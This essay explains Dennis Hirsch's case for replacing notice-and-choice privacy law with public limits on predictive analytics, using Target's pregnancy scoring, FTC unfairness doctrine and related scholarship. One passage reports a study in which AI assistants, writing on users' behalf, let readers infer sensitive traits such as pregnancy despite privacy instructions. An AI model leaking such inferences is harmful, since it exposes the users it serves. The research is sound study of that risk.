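# Dennis Hirsch's Argument for Moving Privacy Law from Individual Control to Social Protection

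## Notice and choice, and Hirsch's comparison of privacy with the environment

*From Individual Control to Social Protection* is an article on privacy law that the American legal scholar Dennis Hirsch published in the *Maryland Law Review* in 2020. It is about predictive analytics, which uses correlations in data about many people to infer facts about one person or predict that person's behaviour. Hirsch argues that people cannot protect themselves against such inferences by managing their own data, and that public authorities should therefore limit what companies may do with it. He thinks the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, could impose these limits without new legislation.

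Hirsch is a professor of law and of computer science at Ohio State University who came to privacy from environmental law. His university profile, *Dennis Hirsch, B.A., J.D.*, lists a 1998 article on an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) programme and a textbook on environmental practice. In 2006 he published two works that apply environmental law to privacy, and he later wrote about the governance of artificial intelligence. Between 2006 and 2016 he relied mainly on the environmental comparison to argue that harm from data use is a social problem that private bargains between companies and customers do not solve.

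### Notice and choice

Notice and choice is the rule that a company may use personal data if it discloses what it does and the person agrees or does not opt out. The rule descends from a code of fair information practices that an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare drew up in 1973, when computer databases were new and people worried about them. Under the code, organisations could not keep secret systems of records about people. People could find out what a record about them contained and how the organisation used it, correct mistakes, and stop information collected for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. Organisations had to keep their records reliable and guard against misuse.

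Congress wrote a version of the code into the Privacy Act of 1974, which binds federal agencies. It passed privacy laws for private companies only in particular sectors, such as credit reporting, health care and children's websites. When the FTC took up online privacy in the late 1990s, it condensed the practices into a list headed by notice and choice, and those two became the working rule for most commercial websites.

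Hirsch uses the term "control paradigm" for privacy law that protects people by giving each of them control over their own data. Suppose a supermarket starts a loyalty scheme under such a law and links to its privacy policy from the sign-up form. Once a customer ticks a box, or simply carries on, the supermarket may record her purchases, combine them with data from elsewhere and sell the result, so long as the policy covers all this. If she dislikes the terms, she can do without the card or look for an opt-out. Nobody has to ask whether the use is a good one, because that judgement is left to the customer.

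The FTC enforces notice and choice under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Its deception authority lets it stop practices that mislead consumers, and its unfairness authority covers practices that do consumers more harm than good and that they cannot reasonably avoid. In privacy cases the commission at first relied mainly on deception, since a privacy policy is a public promise and a company that breaks it has misled its customers. Its first internet privacy case, in 1998, alleged that the web-hosting company GeoCities had misled users about what it did with the personal information they gave when they signed up. The FTC could bring such cases without deciding what companies ought to do with data, but a company could still do nearly anything if it promised little or described its practices broadly enough.

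### Smokestacks and personal data

The environmental comparison begins with Hirsch's *Protecting the Inner Environment* (2006), a law review article that likens the information economy's effects on privacy to the smokestack economy's effects on air and water. His book chapter *Is Privacy Regulation the Environmental Law of the Information Age?* (2006) bases the comparison on two ideas from economics, the negative externality and the tragedy of the commons.

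An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it. A steel mill pays for its ore, coal and labour, but unless the law requires it to, it does not pay for the harm its soot does to its neighbours' lungs. Steel is then too cheap, and the mill makes more smoke than it would if it paid for that harm. According to Hirsch, a company that gathers and trades personal data is in much the same position, because it keeps the revenue while the people in its database lose privacy.

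The tragedy of the commons concerns a resource that many people use and nobody controls. A herder who puts one more animal on a shared pasture gets all the benefit from it but bears only a fraction of the damage to the grass. Every herder has the same incentive to add animals, so the herds grow until the pasture fails.

The first idea fits privacy less well than it seems to. Unlike the mill's neighbours, the supermarket's customer is a party to the exchange and has, on paper, accepted its terms. If consent worked as the law assumes, she would hold out for a better discount in return for her privacy, and the bargain would account for her loss. Calling her loss an externality therefore requires showing either that her consent was not meaningful or that the harm reaches other people. Hirsch's 2020 article argues the first, and Omri Ben-Shahar, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has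 argued the second.

In the 2006 chapter, Hirsch looked to the history of environmental regulation for remedies. Under the first generation of rules, which lawyers call command and control, agencies set uniform limits or prescribed equipment. The second generation required results but let firms choose how to achieve them. Hirsch thought information businesses change too quickly for command and control, and he favoured the second generation. He had studied such tools for years. His 1998 article discussed Project XL, an EPA programme that let firms depart from standard rules if they achieved better environmental results by other means.

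He thought two of these tools could protect personal information and a third could deal with spam:

- An environmental covenant, in the form that Dutch regulators made well known, is an agreement between government and an industry that fixes goals and leaves the methods to the firms. A negotiated industry code of conduct is the natural privacy counterpart, and Hirsch later spent a Fulbright year in Amsterdam studying Dutch data protection codes.
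- An environmental management system is a set of internal procedures by which a company plans, tracks and improves its own environmental performance.
- An emission fee charges a polluter for each unit released. A spammer can send a million more emails for next to nothing while a million recipients each lose a few seconds, and even a tiny charge per message would change that calculation.

### Oil spills and the glass house

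In 2006 the British data scientist Clive Humby called data "the new oil", and the phrase caught on as a promise of wealth. Hirsch wrote a short version of *The Glass House Effect* in 2013 and published the full version in 2014. In it he extended the comparison to oil's harms, which people using the slogan had left out, and found counterparts in the data economy to oil spills and to the climate change caused by burning oil.

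Hirsch compared oil spills to data spills, breaches that expose personal records. He drew lessons from the history of American oil pollution law, which long favoured shippers. An 1851 statute capped a shipowner's liability at the value of the vessel and freight left after the accident. When the tanker *Torrey Canyon* spilled over 100,000 tons of crude into the English Channel in 1967, the cap came to $50, the value of the one remaining lifeboat. Congress rewrote the rules in 1970 and again in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* disaster, and Hirsch credited the new statutes with reducing spills from ships. He thought data breach law resembled oil pollution law before these changes, and he suggested similar reforms.

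| Weakness of the older law | What Congress did about oil | What Hirsch suggested for data |
|---|---|---|
| Many people each suffer a small loss, so nobody sues | The government cleans up and recovers its costs from the polluter | A funded agency investigates the breach, pays for credit monitoring and identity theft recovery, and bills the company |
| Courts compensate only some kinds of damage | Victims can claim for economic loss as well as damage to property | Victims can claim for anxiety, exposure and a raised risk of identity theft |
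| Victims must prove negligence | Strict liability, which requires no proof of fault | Strict liability for data spills |
| Nothing obliges firms to use safer designs | New tankers in US waters must have double hulls | Firms must build in privacy protection, perhaps including two-factor identification |

These suggestions are much firmer than those of 2006. Requiring double hulls is command and control in its plainest form, because the state prescribes the equipment. A rule requiring two-factor identification would also be command and control.

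The other counterpart is the glass house effect, in which personal data builds up even when no database leaks, much as carbon builds up in the atmosphere even when no tanker spills oil. Writing soon after the 2013 revelations about surveillance by the US National Security Agency, Hirsch said that people who feel watched experiment less and avoid controversy, and so may not become the people they want to be. He proposed investing in "clean data" technologies such as encryption and anonymisation, which he saw as the equivalent of wind and solar power.

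The legal lessons are strongest for the data spill, because a breach has a date, a responsible company and costs that an agency can calculate. The glass house effect has none of these, yet it is closer to the problem Hirsch took up in 2020, in which a company holds data lawfully and uses it as it intends. The essay offers a vivid image of the glass house effect and calls for research funding, but it proposes no legal rule to address it.

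### Trust as a fishery, and privacy inside the firm

Hirsch (2016) returned to the commons idea in *Privacy, Public Goods, and the Tragedy of the Trust Commons*, a reply to Fairfield and Engel (2015). In *Privacy as a Public Good*, Fairfield and Engel had argued that privacy has aspects of a public good, and that communities might look after such goods without heavy-handed government. They drew on experiments showing that people in groups cooperate more than standard economic theory predicts, especially when they can communicate or punish free riders. Hirsch focused on companies instead. Companies all depend on users' willingness to hand over data, and he compared that trust to a fishery, which renews itself under moderate fishing and collapses under too much.

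Suppose, to use invented figures, that a hundred companies rely on user trust, and one of them can earn $1 million from an intrusive practice that destroys $5 million worth of that trust. If the loss spreads evenly, that company bears only $50,000 of it and gains $950,000 overall. If all hundred do the same, each earns $1 million but loses $5 million. One company's restraint would barely reduce the losses, so the companies themselves have an interest in a common rule.

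This is a clever argument for regulation, since it appeals to the companies being regulated. But it protects people only from practices they notice, because a company loses no trust over inferences it draws in secret. *Managing the Ambient Trust Commons*, a later article that also treats trust as a common resource, gives a good account of the temptation facing firms, which need trust to keep consumers online but earn their money by exploiting it.

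Hirsch and King (2015) expand on the management system from the 2006 chapter in *Big Data Sustainability*, a draft that appeared in a law review the next year. The paper begins with the failure of inBloom, a non-profit with $100 million in foundation money that wanted to turn school records into personalised teaching advice. Parents objected to its 400 data fields, which covered matters such as disabilities and family violence, and feared that the records would follow their children into adult life. School districts and then whole states withdrew, and inBloom closed.

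Hirsch and King take their remedy from factory management. Early environmental managers reviewed products after engineers had designed them, which made the managers unpopular and their fixes expensive. Companies that borrowed from Toyota's production methods treated pollution as a defect and put the environmental manager on the design team. Hirsch and King likewise want privacy staff to work beside data scientists from the start, rather than have a review board vet finished proposals. The advice is sensible but limited, because it covers when in a project someone should think about harm but leaves the company to decide how much harm is too much.

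### How far the comparison holds

Privacy loss is harder to measure than pollution. A regulator can put a meter in a chimney, and doctors can relate the readings to disease. Privacy loss has no standard unit, and people's own valuations of it are unstable. Froomkin (2015), in *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution*, collects research which found that people accept an intrusion in return for payment much more readily than they pay to avoid one, that they tend to be content with whatever level of privacy they already have, and that their stated concern about privacy does not systematically match their choices. *The Pursuit of Privacy in a World Where Information Control Is Failing*, an article on the website of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that because privacy is subjective, the United States may never have a widely accepted legal standard for privacy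 harms, and that this is one reason not to expand regulation.

Environmental law has faced a milder form of the same problem. Economists who ask people to value a wetland also get much higher figures when they ask what would compensate for its loss than when they ask what people would pay to save it. Legislatures protected wetlands anyway, but the difficulty still affects the choice of regulatory tool. A fee, unlike a code or management system, requires a price per unit of harm. Setting that price is feasible for spam, where the units are messages, but much harder for a profile of someone's habits.

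Disagreement over what counts as harm is the more serious problem. Hardly anyone wants soot, but plenty of people like personalised recommendations that others find intrusive. If tastes differ that much, letting each person choose looks better than setting one limit for all, and this is probably the best argument for notice and choice. But the argument is weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the person choosing.

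Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, applies the comparison with pollution to data collection that people often have no chance to refuse. His main concern is surveillance in and through public spaces, where pedestrians have no privacy policy to decline. One example is the New York police network of more than 3,500 cameras, licence-plate readers and other sensors. Froomkin models his proposal on the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires environmental impact statements for environmentally sensitive projects. Anyone planning mass surveillance would first have to publish a privacy impact notice that describes the plan and analyses its effects, and would risk a lawsuit and delay if the analysis was poor. He would apply the idea to both public and private data collection, and sketches how it might extend to online spaces such as Facebook.

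Froomkin treats the measurement problem as a reason to act. He says regulators know little about the harms of surveillance and will need to know much more before they can make the case for substantive regulation in the United States. He therefore wants the law to begin by requiring disclosure. He anticipates the objection that notice is worthless. His notices differ from privacy policies because they come before the project and inform public debate, rather than an individual's decision to click. But they still only require disclosure, so a city or company that discloses fully may go ahead.

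In *Data Pollution*, Ben-Shahar (2018) moves further from a focus on the individual. He argues that the information people give affects others and degrades public goods, and that lawyers have largely ignored this. An example from outside his article is a map of exercise routes that the fitness company Strava published in 2017, which showed the layout of military bases. Each runner had some choice about sharing a route, but no runner was entitled to trade away a base's security. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, people trade their data at prices that leave out the harm to everyone else, so even a perfectly informed customer would sell too much.

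If that is right, better privacy policies cannot help. Contract binds only those who agree to it, and Ben-Shahar thinks contract, tort and disclosure law fail here as they once failed against industrial pollution. He considers three replacements from environmental law: restrictions on production, a tax modeled on a carbon tax, and liability for emissions. The last two again raise the problem of quantifying harm. But his account does fix the weak point in Hirsch's 2006 comparison, since the people harmed are now outside the agreement. Pałka (2020), in *Data Management Law for the 2020s*, finds that data analytics also affects outsiders, because one person's disclosure helps companies infer things about other people.

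### From the environment to social protection

The abstract of Hirsch's 2020 article, *From Individual Control to Social Protection*, does not mention pollution or environmental law. In it, Hirsch places his argument among other proposals for privacy law after the control paradigm and looks to the FTC Act for a legal basis. He keeps the view from his earlier work that companies' use of data does harm that individual bargains will not prevent, but he now lists bias, manipulation and unfair procedures as harms alongside lost privacy.

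The larger change is in who decides how to protect privacy. The tools Hirsch preferred in 2006 gave industry a large part in that decision, through negotiated codes and internal procedures. In 2020 he wanted a public authority to draw the line between fair and unfair uses of data. He calls this social protection, and its limits apply even if the individual agreed to the use. The change was not a steady one. He had earlier suggested strict liability and mandatory safeguards for data spills, and in 2015, the same year as the draft on management systems, he published *That's Unfair! Or is it?*, on big data, discrimination and the FTC's unfairness authority.

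## Why individual control fails against prediction

Hirsch's case against the control paradigm depends on a distinction between surface data and latent data. Surface data is what a person knowingly or unknowingly gives off, such as a purchase record. Latent data is what analysis infers from it, often something more sensitive, such as a pregnancy. The argument in *From Individual Control to Social Protection* runs in five steps:

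1. Companies use predictive analytics to infer latent data from surface data.
2. People cannot foresee these inferences.
3. Their choice to share surface data is therefore not meaningful.
4. Prediction also causes harms that control over data was never meant to prevent, namely bias, manipulation and procedural unfairness.
5. Privacy law therefore needs a basis other than individual control.

Two independent reasons support the conclusion. According to steps 1 to 3, people consent without knowing what they are consenting to. According to step 4, some harms would remain even if they knew. For example, an employer's hiring model could still favour men even if every job applicant understood what the employer could infer from a CV. The first problem would also remain without the second, since shoppers would still give away facts they had not meant to disclose even if no company used predictions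 unfairly. Hirsch presents the two as separate reasons in a short essay for the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a business-oriented think tank, so a critic has to answer both.

They do not prove quite the same thing, though. Better information might cure uninformed consent, and bias might be a job for discrimination law.

### Target's pregnancy score

In the standard example, Duhigg (2012) reported in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* how the American retailer Target tried to find pregnant customers before its rivals learned of the births from public records.

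Where possible, Target gave each shopper a Guest ID number and linked it to her purchases, the coupons she used, the emails she opened and her visits to its website. To learn how pregnancy showed up in these records, Target statistician Andrew Pole began with the company's baby-shower registry, where women had willingly given their due dates. Women on the registry bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester. In the first 20 weeks, they stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc. Sudden purchases of scent-free soap, large bags of cotton balls, hand sanitiser and washcloths suggested that the birth was near.

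Pole found about 25 products that together let him give any shopper a "pregnancy prediction" score and estimate her due date. One employee illustrated the score with an invented customer who had bought cocoa-butter lotion, a large handbag, zinc and magnesium supplements and a bright blue rug. She might have an 87% chance of being pregnant, although no single item reveals much. Pole then scored every regular female shopper in Target's national database and produced a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

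Target could now time its coupons to the stage of a pregnancy. When it tested mailings on a small sample of women, some reacted badly. The company then placed lawn mowers next to nappies and wineglasses next to infant clothes in the mailings to make the selection look random. An executive told Duhigg that women used the coupons as long as they did not think the company had spied on them.

The best-known part of the story is the least certain. A father reportedly complained at a store outside Minneapolis that Target was sending baby coupons to his daughter, who was still in high school, and later apologised because she was pregnant. The account comes from one employee who took part in the conversation. Target told Duhigg that almost all his statements contained inaccuracies but would not identify them. Hirsch retells the story and gives the girl's age as fifteen, but Duhigg does not give her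 age. Piatetsky (2014) reports in *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* that Eric Siegel, who ran the conference where Pole had presented his work, thought it unlikely that the model had identified the girl. She may simply have been put in the wrong marketing group.

Hirsch's argument does not depend on her case. The disguised coupons are better evidence because they show a company inferring a sensitive fact about customers and then deliberately hiding the inference from them.

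Piatetsky also quotes a more awkward explanation for the lawn mowers from the statistician Kaiser Fung, who thought Target mixed its offers because many of the women receiving them were not pregnant. Some invented figures show how this could happen even with a good model. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 shoppers are pregnant, and the model correctly flags 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 1,600 pregnant women and 4,900 other shoppers, so only about a quarter of those on the list are pregnant. That is far above the 2% rate among all shoppers, which makes the list very useful for selling nappies, but it doesn't reliably show whether any one woman is pregnant.

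### How accurate the inferences are

The classic measurement is a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel. They collected the Facebook likes, demographic profiles and personality test results of more than 58,000 volunteers, compressed the likes into a smaller set of variables, and used regression to predict each person's traits. Given one gay and one heterosexual man, the model could tell which was which 88% of the time. The figure was 95% for Black and white Americans and 85% for Democrats and Republicans. These figures are for telling apart two people from different groups, so they do not mean that 88% of the men the model would label gay are gay. The likes that predicted a trait were rarely obviously related to it. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay groups, and one of the best predictors of high intelligence was liking curly fries.

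Language models have since made it possible to draw such inferences from ordinary writing, without first assembling a database of likes. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, put the accuracy of open-source models at around 50% for attributes such as age, gender and location before any defence is applied. This average is hard to interpret because random guessing would get gender right about half the time but almost never get a city right. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, found that even basic classifiers trained on online comments often beat a naive guess at the writer's gender, country of origin or personality type, though the results varied with the subject under discussion.

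Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, studied what AI assistants reveal when they write on a user's behalf. They invented ten users and gave the assistant memories of each one's life, including records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy or financial distress. The assistant then handled a routine task such as booking a hotel, and a second model guessed the attribute from the incoming request and the assistant's reply. To correct for lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted the rate at which the second model named the attribute when the memory held no sensitive records. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of five replies revealed the attribute when the assistant had instructions to protect privacy.

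| Assistant | Reply named the attribute | Reader could infer it within three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The clues to a pregnancy included requests for pasteurised food, an aisle seat and a room near a toilet. The users were synthetic and a model read their messages, so the percentages may not hold for real correspondence. Even so, an instruction that nearly eliminated disclosure left much of the inference possible, and privacy law that concentrates on disclosure has the same weakness.

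Indirect inference of personal attributes is understudied, accounting for only 5.8% of the published work that *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) reviewed. But Hirsch's first premise would fail only if predictions were very inaccurate, because companies act on weak correlations whenever doing so is profitable. *Big Data and Due Process* points out that even an inaccurate picture of a person can affect her life and livelihood. For example, a woman may lose a job because an employer wrongly infers that she is pregnant, even though the employer has learned no secret about her.

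### Whether people can see them coming

*Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested the second premise on 240 American adults. Each participant read four short texts and rated how likely a language model was to infer each of eight attributes, such as age, income or occupation. Only one of these attributes could be inferred from each text. Participants identified it 48% of the time on average, compared with 40% for random guessing. They did best on location and worst on occupation. One writer said that people respected him more for driving them around after he turned 30, and the model inferred that he drove a taxi.

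The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the text so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28% of their rewrites succeeded, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's when it had the same information. Most people changed the wording but left the clue in. Their task was also easier than a shopper's, because they knew the study was about inference and had only a few sentences to inspect, while a shopper has years of purchases and no reason to think about them. However, participants also often expected inferences that the model could not make.

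Someone might reply that consent does not require this much foresight. Patients agree to operations without understanding the biochemistry, and most shoppers have some idea that companies use loyalty card data for marketing. Perhaps it is enough to know that a company will draw conclusions, without knowing which ones. Also, 28% of Wang and colleagues' participants were not at all concerned about any of the four attributes they saw.

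The medical comparison is weak because a surgeon knows what the operation is. Hirsch, Bartley and colleagues (2024), in *Business Data Ethics*, interviewed people who manage data ethics at companies or advise them. Several said that a company often collects a large dataset, often from several sources, before it knows what correlations it will look for. One said that valid consent would have to cover everything the company might ever want to do. The interviewees came from a small group of firms already worried about the problem, so they do not represent business in general. But the problem they describe follows from how the technique works, and a longer privacy policy cannot warn customers about inferences the company cannot foresee.

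That leaves blanket consent, which is a real choice for someone who does not care what a company infers, but a poor one for the 44% of participants who had at least slight concerns about all four attributes. In *Data Ethics* (2019), Hirsch concludes that people who share surface information cannot know what latent information they are also sharing, and so cannot meaningfully choose to share the latent information. This seems right for most customers.

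### One person's consent, another person's exposure

Pole learned the signs of pregnancy from women who had joined Target's registry and used them to score women who had not. The women on the registry may have understood what they were consenting to, but their consent also exposed women who had never joined. The abstract of the 2020 article does not address this feature of Target's model.

Pałka bases his argument on this pattern. A company can infer someone's race from her taste in music, but only by comparing it with data about millions of other listeners. He concludes that an individual is "neither cognitively capable nor normatively competent" to agree to such uses. The cognitive claim is Hirsch's point about foresight. The normative claim is that a customer has no right to accept harm on behalf of outsiders, who are also the concern of Ben-Shahar's argument.

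In *Predictive privacy*, Mühlhoff (2021) describes how a company learns a statistical pattern from the people who supplied the data, then uses that knowledge about a group to make a claim about one person. The suppliers can be anonymous because the pattern does not depend on their names. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy statute, does not cover anonymous information, so its consent rules do not apply when a company builds a model from properly anonymised records. Those rules do apply when the company uses the model on an identifiable person, but by then it can already make the prediction. Hirsch and colleagues describe a similar gap in the United States, where privacy law generally covers only personally identifiable information.

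A defender of individual control can answer that learning from groups is harmless in itself. Doctors discovered what smoking does by studying other people's lungs, and no smoker has a right to stop them. On this view, the harm comes only when a company applies the pattern to someone, which requires her own surface data, and she can withhold that. The reply is fair where withholding is easy, as when a shopper pays cash and refuses the loyalty card. But she cannot so easily keep her purchases, searches, messages and location from every company that might hold a model, and each new model makes some harmless-looking record more revealing than it was when she shared it. *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* goes further and argues that individual claims and remedies cannot represent the interests of a whole population.

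### Harms that consent does not address

Bias is the clearest case for Hirsch's fourth premise. Amazon developed a tool to sort job applications and trained it on the CVs of its existing employees, most of them men. The tool learned to reject CVs that mentioned a women's college or a women's sports team. Amazon noticed the bias and abandoned the project. Better notice to applicants would not have corrected the tool, and a woman could have withheld her data only by not applying.

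But American law already prohibits sex discrimination in hiring, so the example does not show that privacy law must change. Hirsch gives a better example in his 2015 article, in which a lender identifies people with a raised risk of a heart attack and refuses them loans. These people are not legally disabled and belong to no protected group. Many of them will never have a heart attack, and some will have changed their habits to avoid one. But the practice may lower interest rates for everybody else. Hirsch does not think the answer is obvious, so he wants somebody to weigh the costs and benefits. If the law required only consent, lenders could continue the practice without that assessment, because borrowers have to sign the consent form to get a loan.

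The evidence on manipulation is weaker. Hirsch cites Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that inferred personality types from Facebook likes and aimed advertisements at them, and suggests that it may have swayed the 2016 presidential election. That is a large claim for a technique with small measured effects. Fortune (2021) described research in which matching advertisements to personality raised purchases from about 1 to about 1.5 per 10,000 viewers. Across ten million viewers, that would mean 500 extra sales, which a company might value but which is far from control over people's minds. A technique with a small average effect can still seriously harm a few people. Hirsch and colleagues imagine a business that detects the early signs of dementia and offers those customers predatory loans, which would be objectionable even if most of them ignored the offer.

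Procedural unfairness concerns how a company reaches a decision. An employee who loses a promotion because of a score may have no way to learn which data produced it or to contest it. Human managers also make mistakes and hide their reasons, but an employee can at least ask them. Predictions can also help bring about what they predict. In an example from *Against Predictive Optimization*, a court that expects a defendant to reoffend may set a higher bail, which can itself make reoffending more likely. The prediction then looks accurate, and the defendant has no chance to show what would have happened with a lower bail.

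### Can the law repair individual control?

Several proposals would keep individuals in control of their data and give them better tools. In a 2024 white paper from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Jennifer King and Caroline Meinhardt recommended making data collection opt-in by default and supporting data intermediaries, organisations that would exercise people's data rights for them. In 2013, Ira Rubinstein, a legal scholar at New York University, argued for personal data services, which let people store their own data and decide which companies may use it.

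Under an opt-in rule, companies would collect less data from customers who don't bother to opt out, but people who opt in would still not know what a company can infer. Intermediaries are the best answer to Hirsch's point about foresight, because an organisation acting for a million members could hire analysts to study a company's models and could bargain over how the company uses them. But an intermediary represents only its members, and data that they agree to share can still train a model that exposes other people.

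Another approach is to give people rights over inferences. California's privacy statute already treats inferences that a company draws to build a consumer profile as personal information. A right to see and correct them would work well for a woman whom a retailer wrongly lists as pregnant, but not for someone disputing a forecast. A borrower with a 30% predicted chance of default cannot prove the figure false, even by repaying the loan. A review in Jotwell of work on algorithmic prediction describes such predictions as lying in a grey zone between true and false data. The right also puts the burden on the individual, who must find the inference before she can dispute it.

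Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, two American law professors, doubt that any such tools will help. In a 2024 essay on Franz Kafka, they argue that people who receive control over their data will give it straight back, and will often blame themselves when doing so causes harm. In Tech Policy Press' *What Kafka Can Teach Us About Privacy in the Age of AI*, one of them says that they had long discussed the limits of privacy as control and consent, and that the law's usual tools for enhancing autonomy were not working. They want the law to create a societal structure that keeps the use of personal data within bounds. Their conclusion is close to Hirsch's, but they start from people's lack of power, while he starts from their lack of knowledge. An expert intermediary could help if Hirsch is right about foresight, but if Solove and Hartzog are right, people would sign whatever the intermediary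 gave them.

The remaining objection is that overriding consent is paternalistic. Some women would like well-timed coupons for nappies, and those who joined Target's registry had told the company about their pregnancies themselves. Hirsch answered in 2015 that intervention is paternalistic only where people can avoid the harm through their own choices, and that few consumers can avoid harms from data analytics. This answer works for the women whom Target scored without their knowledge, but not for those on the registry, who knew what they were disclosing and could have declined. The objection also doesn't apply when one person's data exposes another, because the person exposed never gave any consent to override.

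## Who should set the limits, and by what test

Social protection is privacy law in which public authorities set substantive standards, which are rules about what a company may do with data rather than about disclosure or consent. Other laws may still require consent, but a customer's consent does not make an unfair use fair.

The approach is risk-based in that the authority weighs the harms of a particular use against its benefits. In *Unfair! Or Is It?*, an opinion piece for privacy professionals, Hirsch gives the example of a profile that predicts who will develop diabetes. A health provider could use it to offer preventive care, and an employer could use it to reject job applicants. The EU's AI Act instead sorts systems into risk classes and assigns duties in advance to a whole category, such as hiring software.

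### Four other proposals

Hirsch's article assesses several earlier proposals for replacing the control paradigm, and its abstract names four.

In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), Yale law professor Jack Balkin argues that the law should treat companies that collect personal data as information fiduciaries. They would owe duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty, as would anyone who later receives the data. A duty of loyalty works well against a company that exploits its own customers, but it gives little guidance when a practice helps some customers and hurts others.

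Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on the norms of its setting. A patient's diagnosis may properly go to her doctor but not to her employer. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, offers the theory as the best reading of "respect for context", a principle that the Obama White House endorsed in 2012. The theory is hard to apply to predictive analytics because people have few settled norms about data that means nothing until someone analyses it, such as a lotion purchase. *Trojan Horse*, which applies the theory as a conscientious judge would, argues that the theory would hasten privacy's demise.

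Danielle Citron's technological due process, as Hirsch and colleagues describe it, applies the courts' ideas of procedural fairness to decisions made by algorithms. A rejected borrower might learn the lender's reasons and have a chance to contest them. This directly addresses procedural unfairness, but a lender could still reject people for bad reasons, even if it explained those reasons fully.

Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, would regulate the use of data instead of its collection. His proposal is the closest to Hirsch's, but a regulator would still need a way to tell which uses to forbid. Hirsch finds one in the FTC's unfairness authority.

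### The unfairness test

Congress banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in 1938 and left the FTC to work out what they were. In a 1964 rule on cigarette labels, the commission said it would consider whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was immoral or unethical, and whether it substantially injured consumers. A policy statement that the FTC sent to the Senate in 1980 made injury the main test and dropped immorality as an independent ground. Congress wrote the new test into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it meets all three conditions:

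1. It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

MacCarthy proposed this test for personal information generally in *New Directions in Privacy* (2010), and Hirsch applied it to prediction in 2015.

Substantial injury usually means loss of money, though a risk to health or safety can also qualify. The 1980 statement excludes trivial and speculative harm but includes a small harm to many people. Hirsch argues that losing access to jobs, loans, insurance or housing clearly meets the standard.

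The second condition makes the failure of consent a reason to regulate. The FTC normally expects consumers to protect themselves by shopping around. It steps in when a seller creates or exploits an obstacle to their choice, as when a furnace company's staff took furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the owners bought parts or services. In its statement, the FTC concedes that consumers could avoid almost any injury by hiring experts to test every product, but says this may be too expensive to be practical. A shopper who would need a data scientist to find out what her purchases reveal is in the same position. Notice and choice leaves her unprotected, but under the unfairness test her ignorance helps the FTC prove its case.

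However, the same condition makes the FTC Act an imperfect means of social protection. A company has a defence if customers could really have avoided the harm, although a signed form alone is not enough. If a company explains a prediction clearly and customers can easily decline it, the FTC loses on the second condition, however objectionable the practice. Social protection as Hirsch defines it would still allow a public authority to forbid the practice.

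The third condition requires the FTC to show that a practice does more harm than good. The commission also counts the drawbacks of its own remedy, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate.

In deciding whether a practice is unfair, the FTC may treat "established public policies" as evidence. Under the 1980 statement, these policies should be widely shared and come from formal sources such as statutes, court decisions and the Constitution. Hirsch's list includes constitutional equal protection, the laws against discrimination in employment, housing and credit, the Fair Credit Reporting Act and the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act. He overstates the statute when he says Congress instructed the FTC to ground its decisions in such policies. Under the statute, the FTC "may" consider them but may not use them as the primary basis for a finding of unfairness. A law against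 genetic discrimination can therefore support a claim that penalising people for a predicted illness does serious harm, but the FTC must still prove all three elements of unfairness.

### CompuCredit and marriage counselling

CompuCredit issued subprime credit cards, for people who generally do not qualify for ordinary ones. It compared past customers who had defaulted with those who had not, and found that the defaulters had used their cards far more often at pawn shops, massage parlours and marriage counsellors. Other warning signs included card use at bars, billiard halls and tyre-retreading shops. Hirsch and colleagues recount that the company then halved the credit limits of current customers who used their cards at these places.

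The FTC sued CompuCredit for deception in 2008, alleging that the company had misrepresented its scoring model. It did not challenge the use of the model itself, so how the practice would have fared under the unfairness test is hypothetical.

The injury is financial, and it may be serious for someone with few other sources of credit. Cardholders also could not avoid it, but only because they didn't know that a counselling charge would count against them. If CompuCredit had announced the policy, some customers could have paid the counsellor in cash, and others might have given up counselling to protect their credit. Disclosure would have weakened the FTC's case that cardholders could not avoid the injury, while possibly doing more damage to marriages.

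For the third condition, suppose that 1,000 customers with $1,000 limits pay for counselling, and that 150 of them will spend up to the limit and default. Halving all the limits saves the company $75,000, but the other 850 customers, who would have paid their bills, each lose $500 of available credit. If that credit is worth more than about $88 to each of them, the practice does more harm than good, even if the company passes on the whole saving through lower interest rates. These invented figures leave out the people whom a lower limit keeps from taking on debt they cannot repay, and the spouses and children of anyone who avoids counselling.

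Public policy gives an unfairness claim some support, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status, and most people who pay for marriage counselling are presumably married. On balance, the FTC would have had a respectable case against the secret use of counselling charges. Its case over pawn shops would have been weaker, because pawning possessions is a more direct sign of financial trouble.

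### Refusing loans to people at risk of a heart attack

Hirsch's example of a lender that refuses loans to people with a raised risk of heart attack meets the first two conditions more easily. A refused loan is a tangible loss, and disclosure would not help borrowers much because they cannot get rid of a health risk by paying cash.

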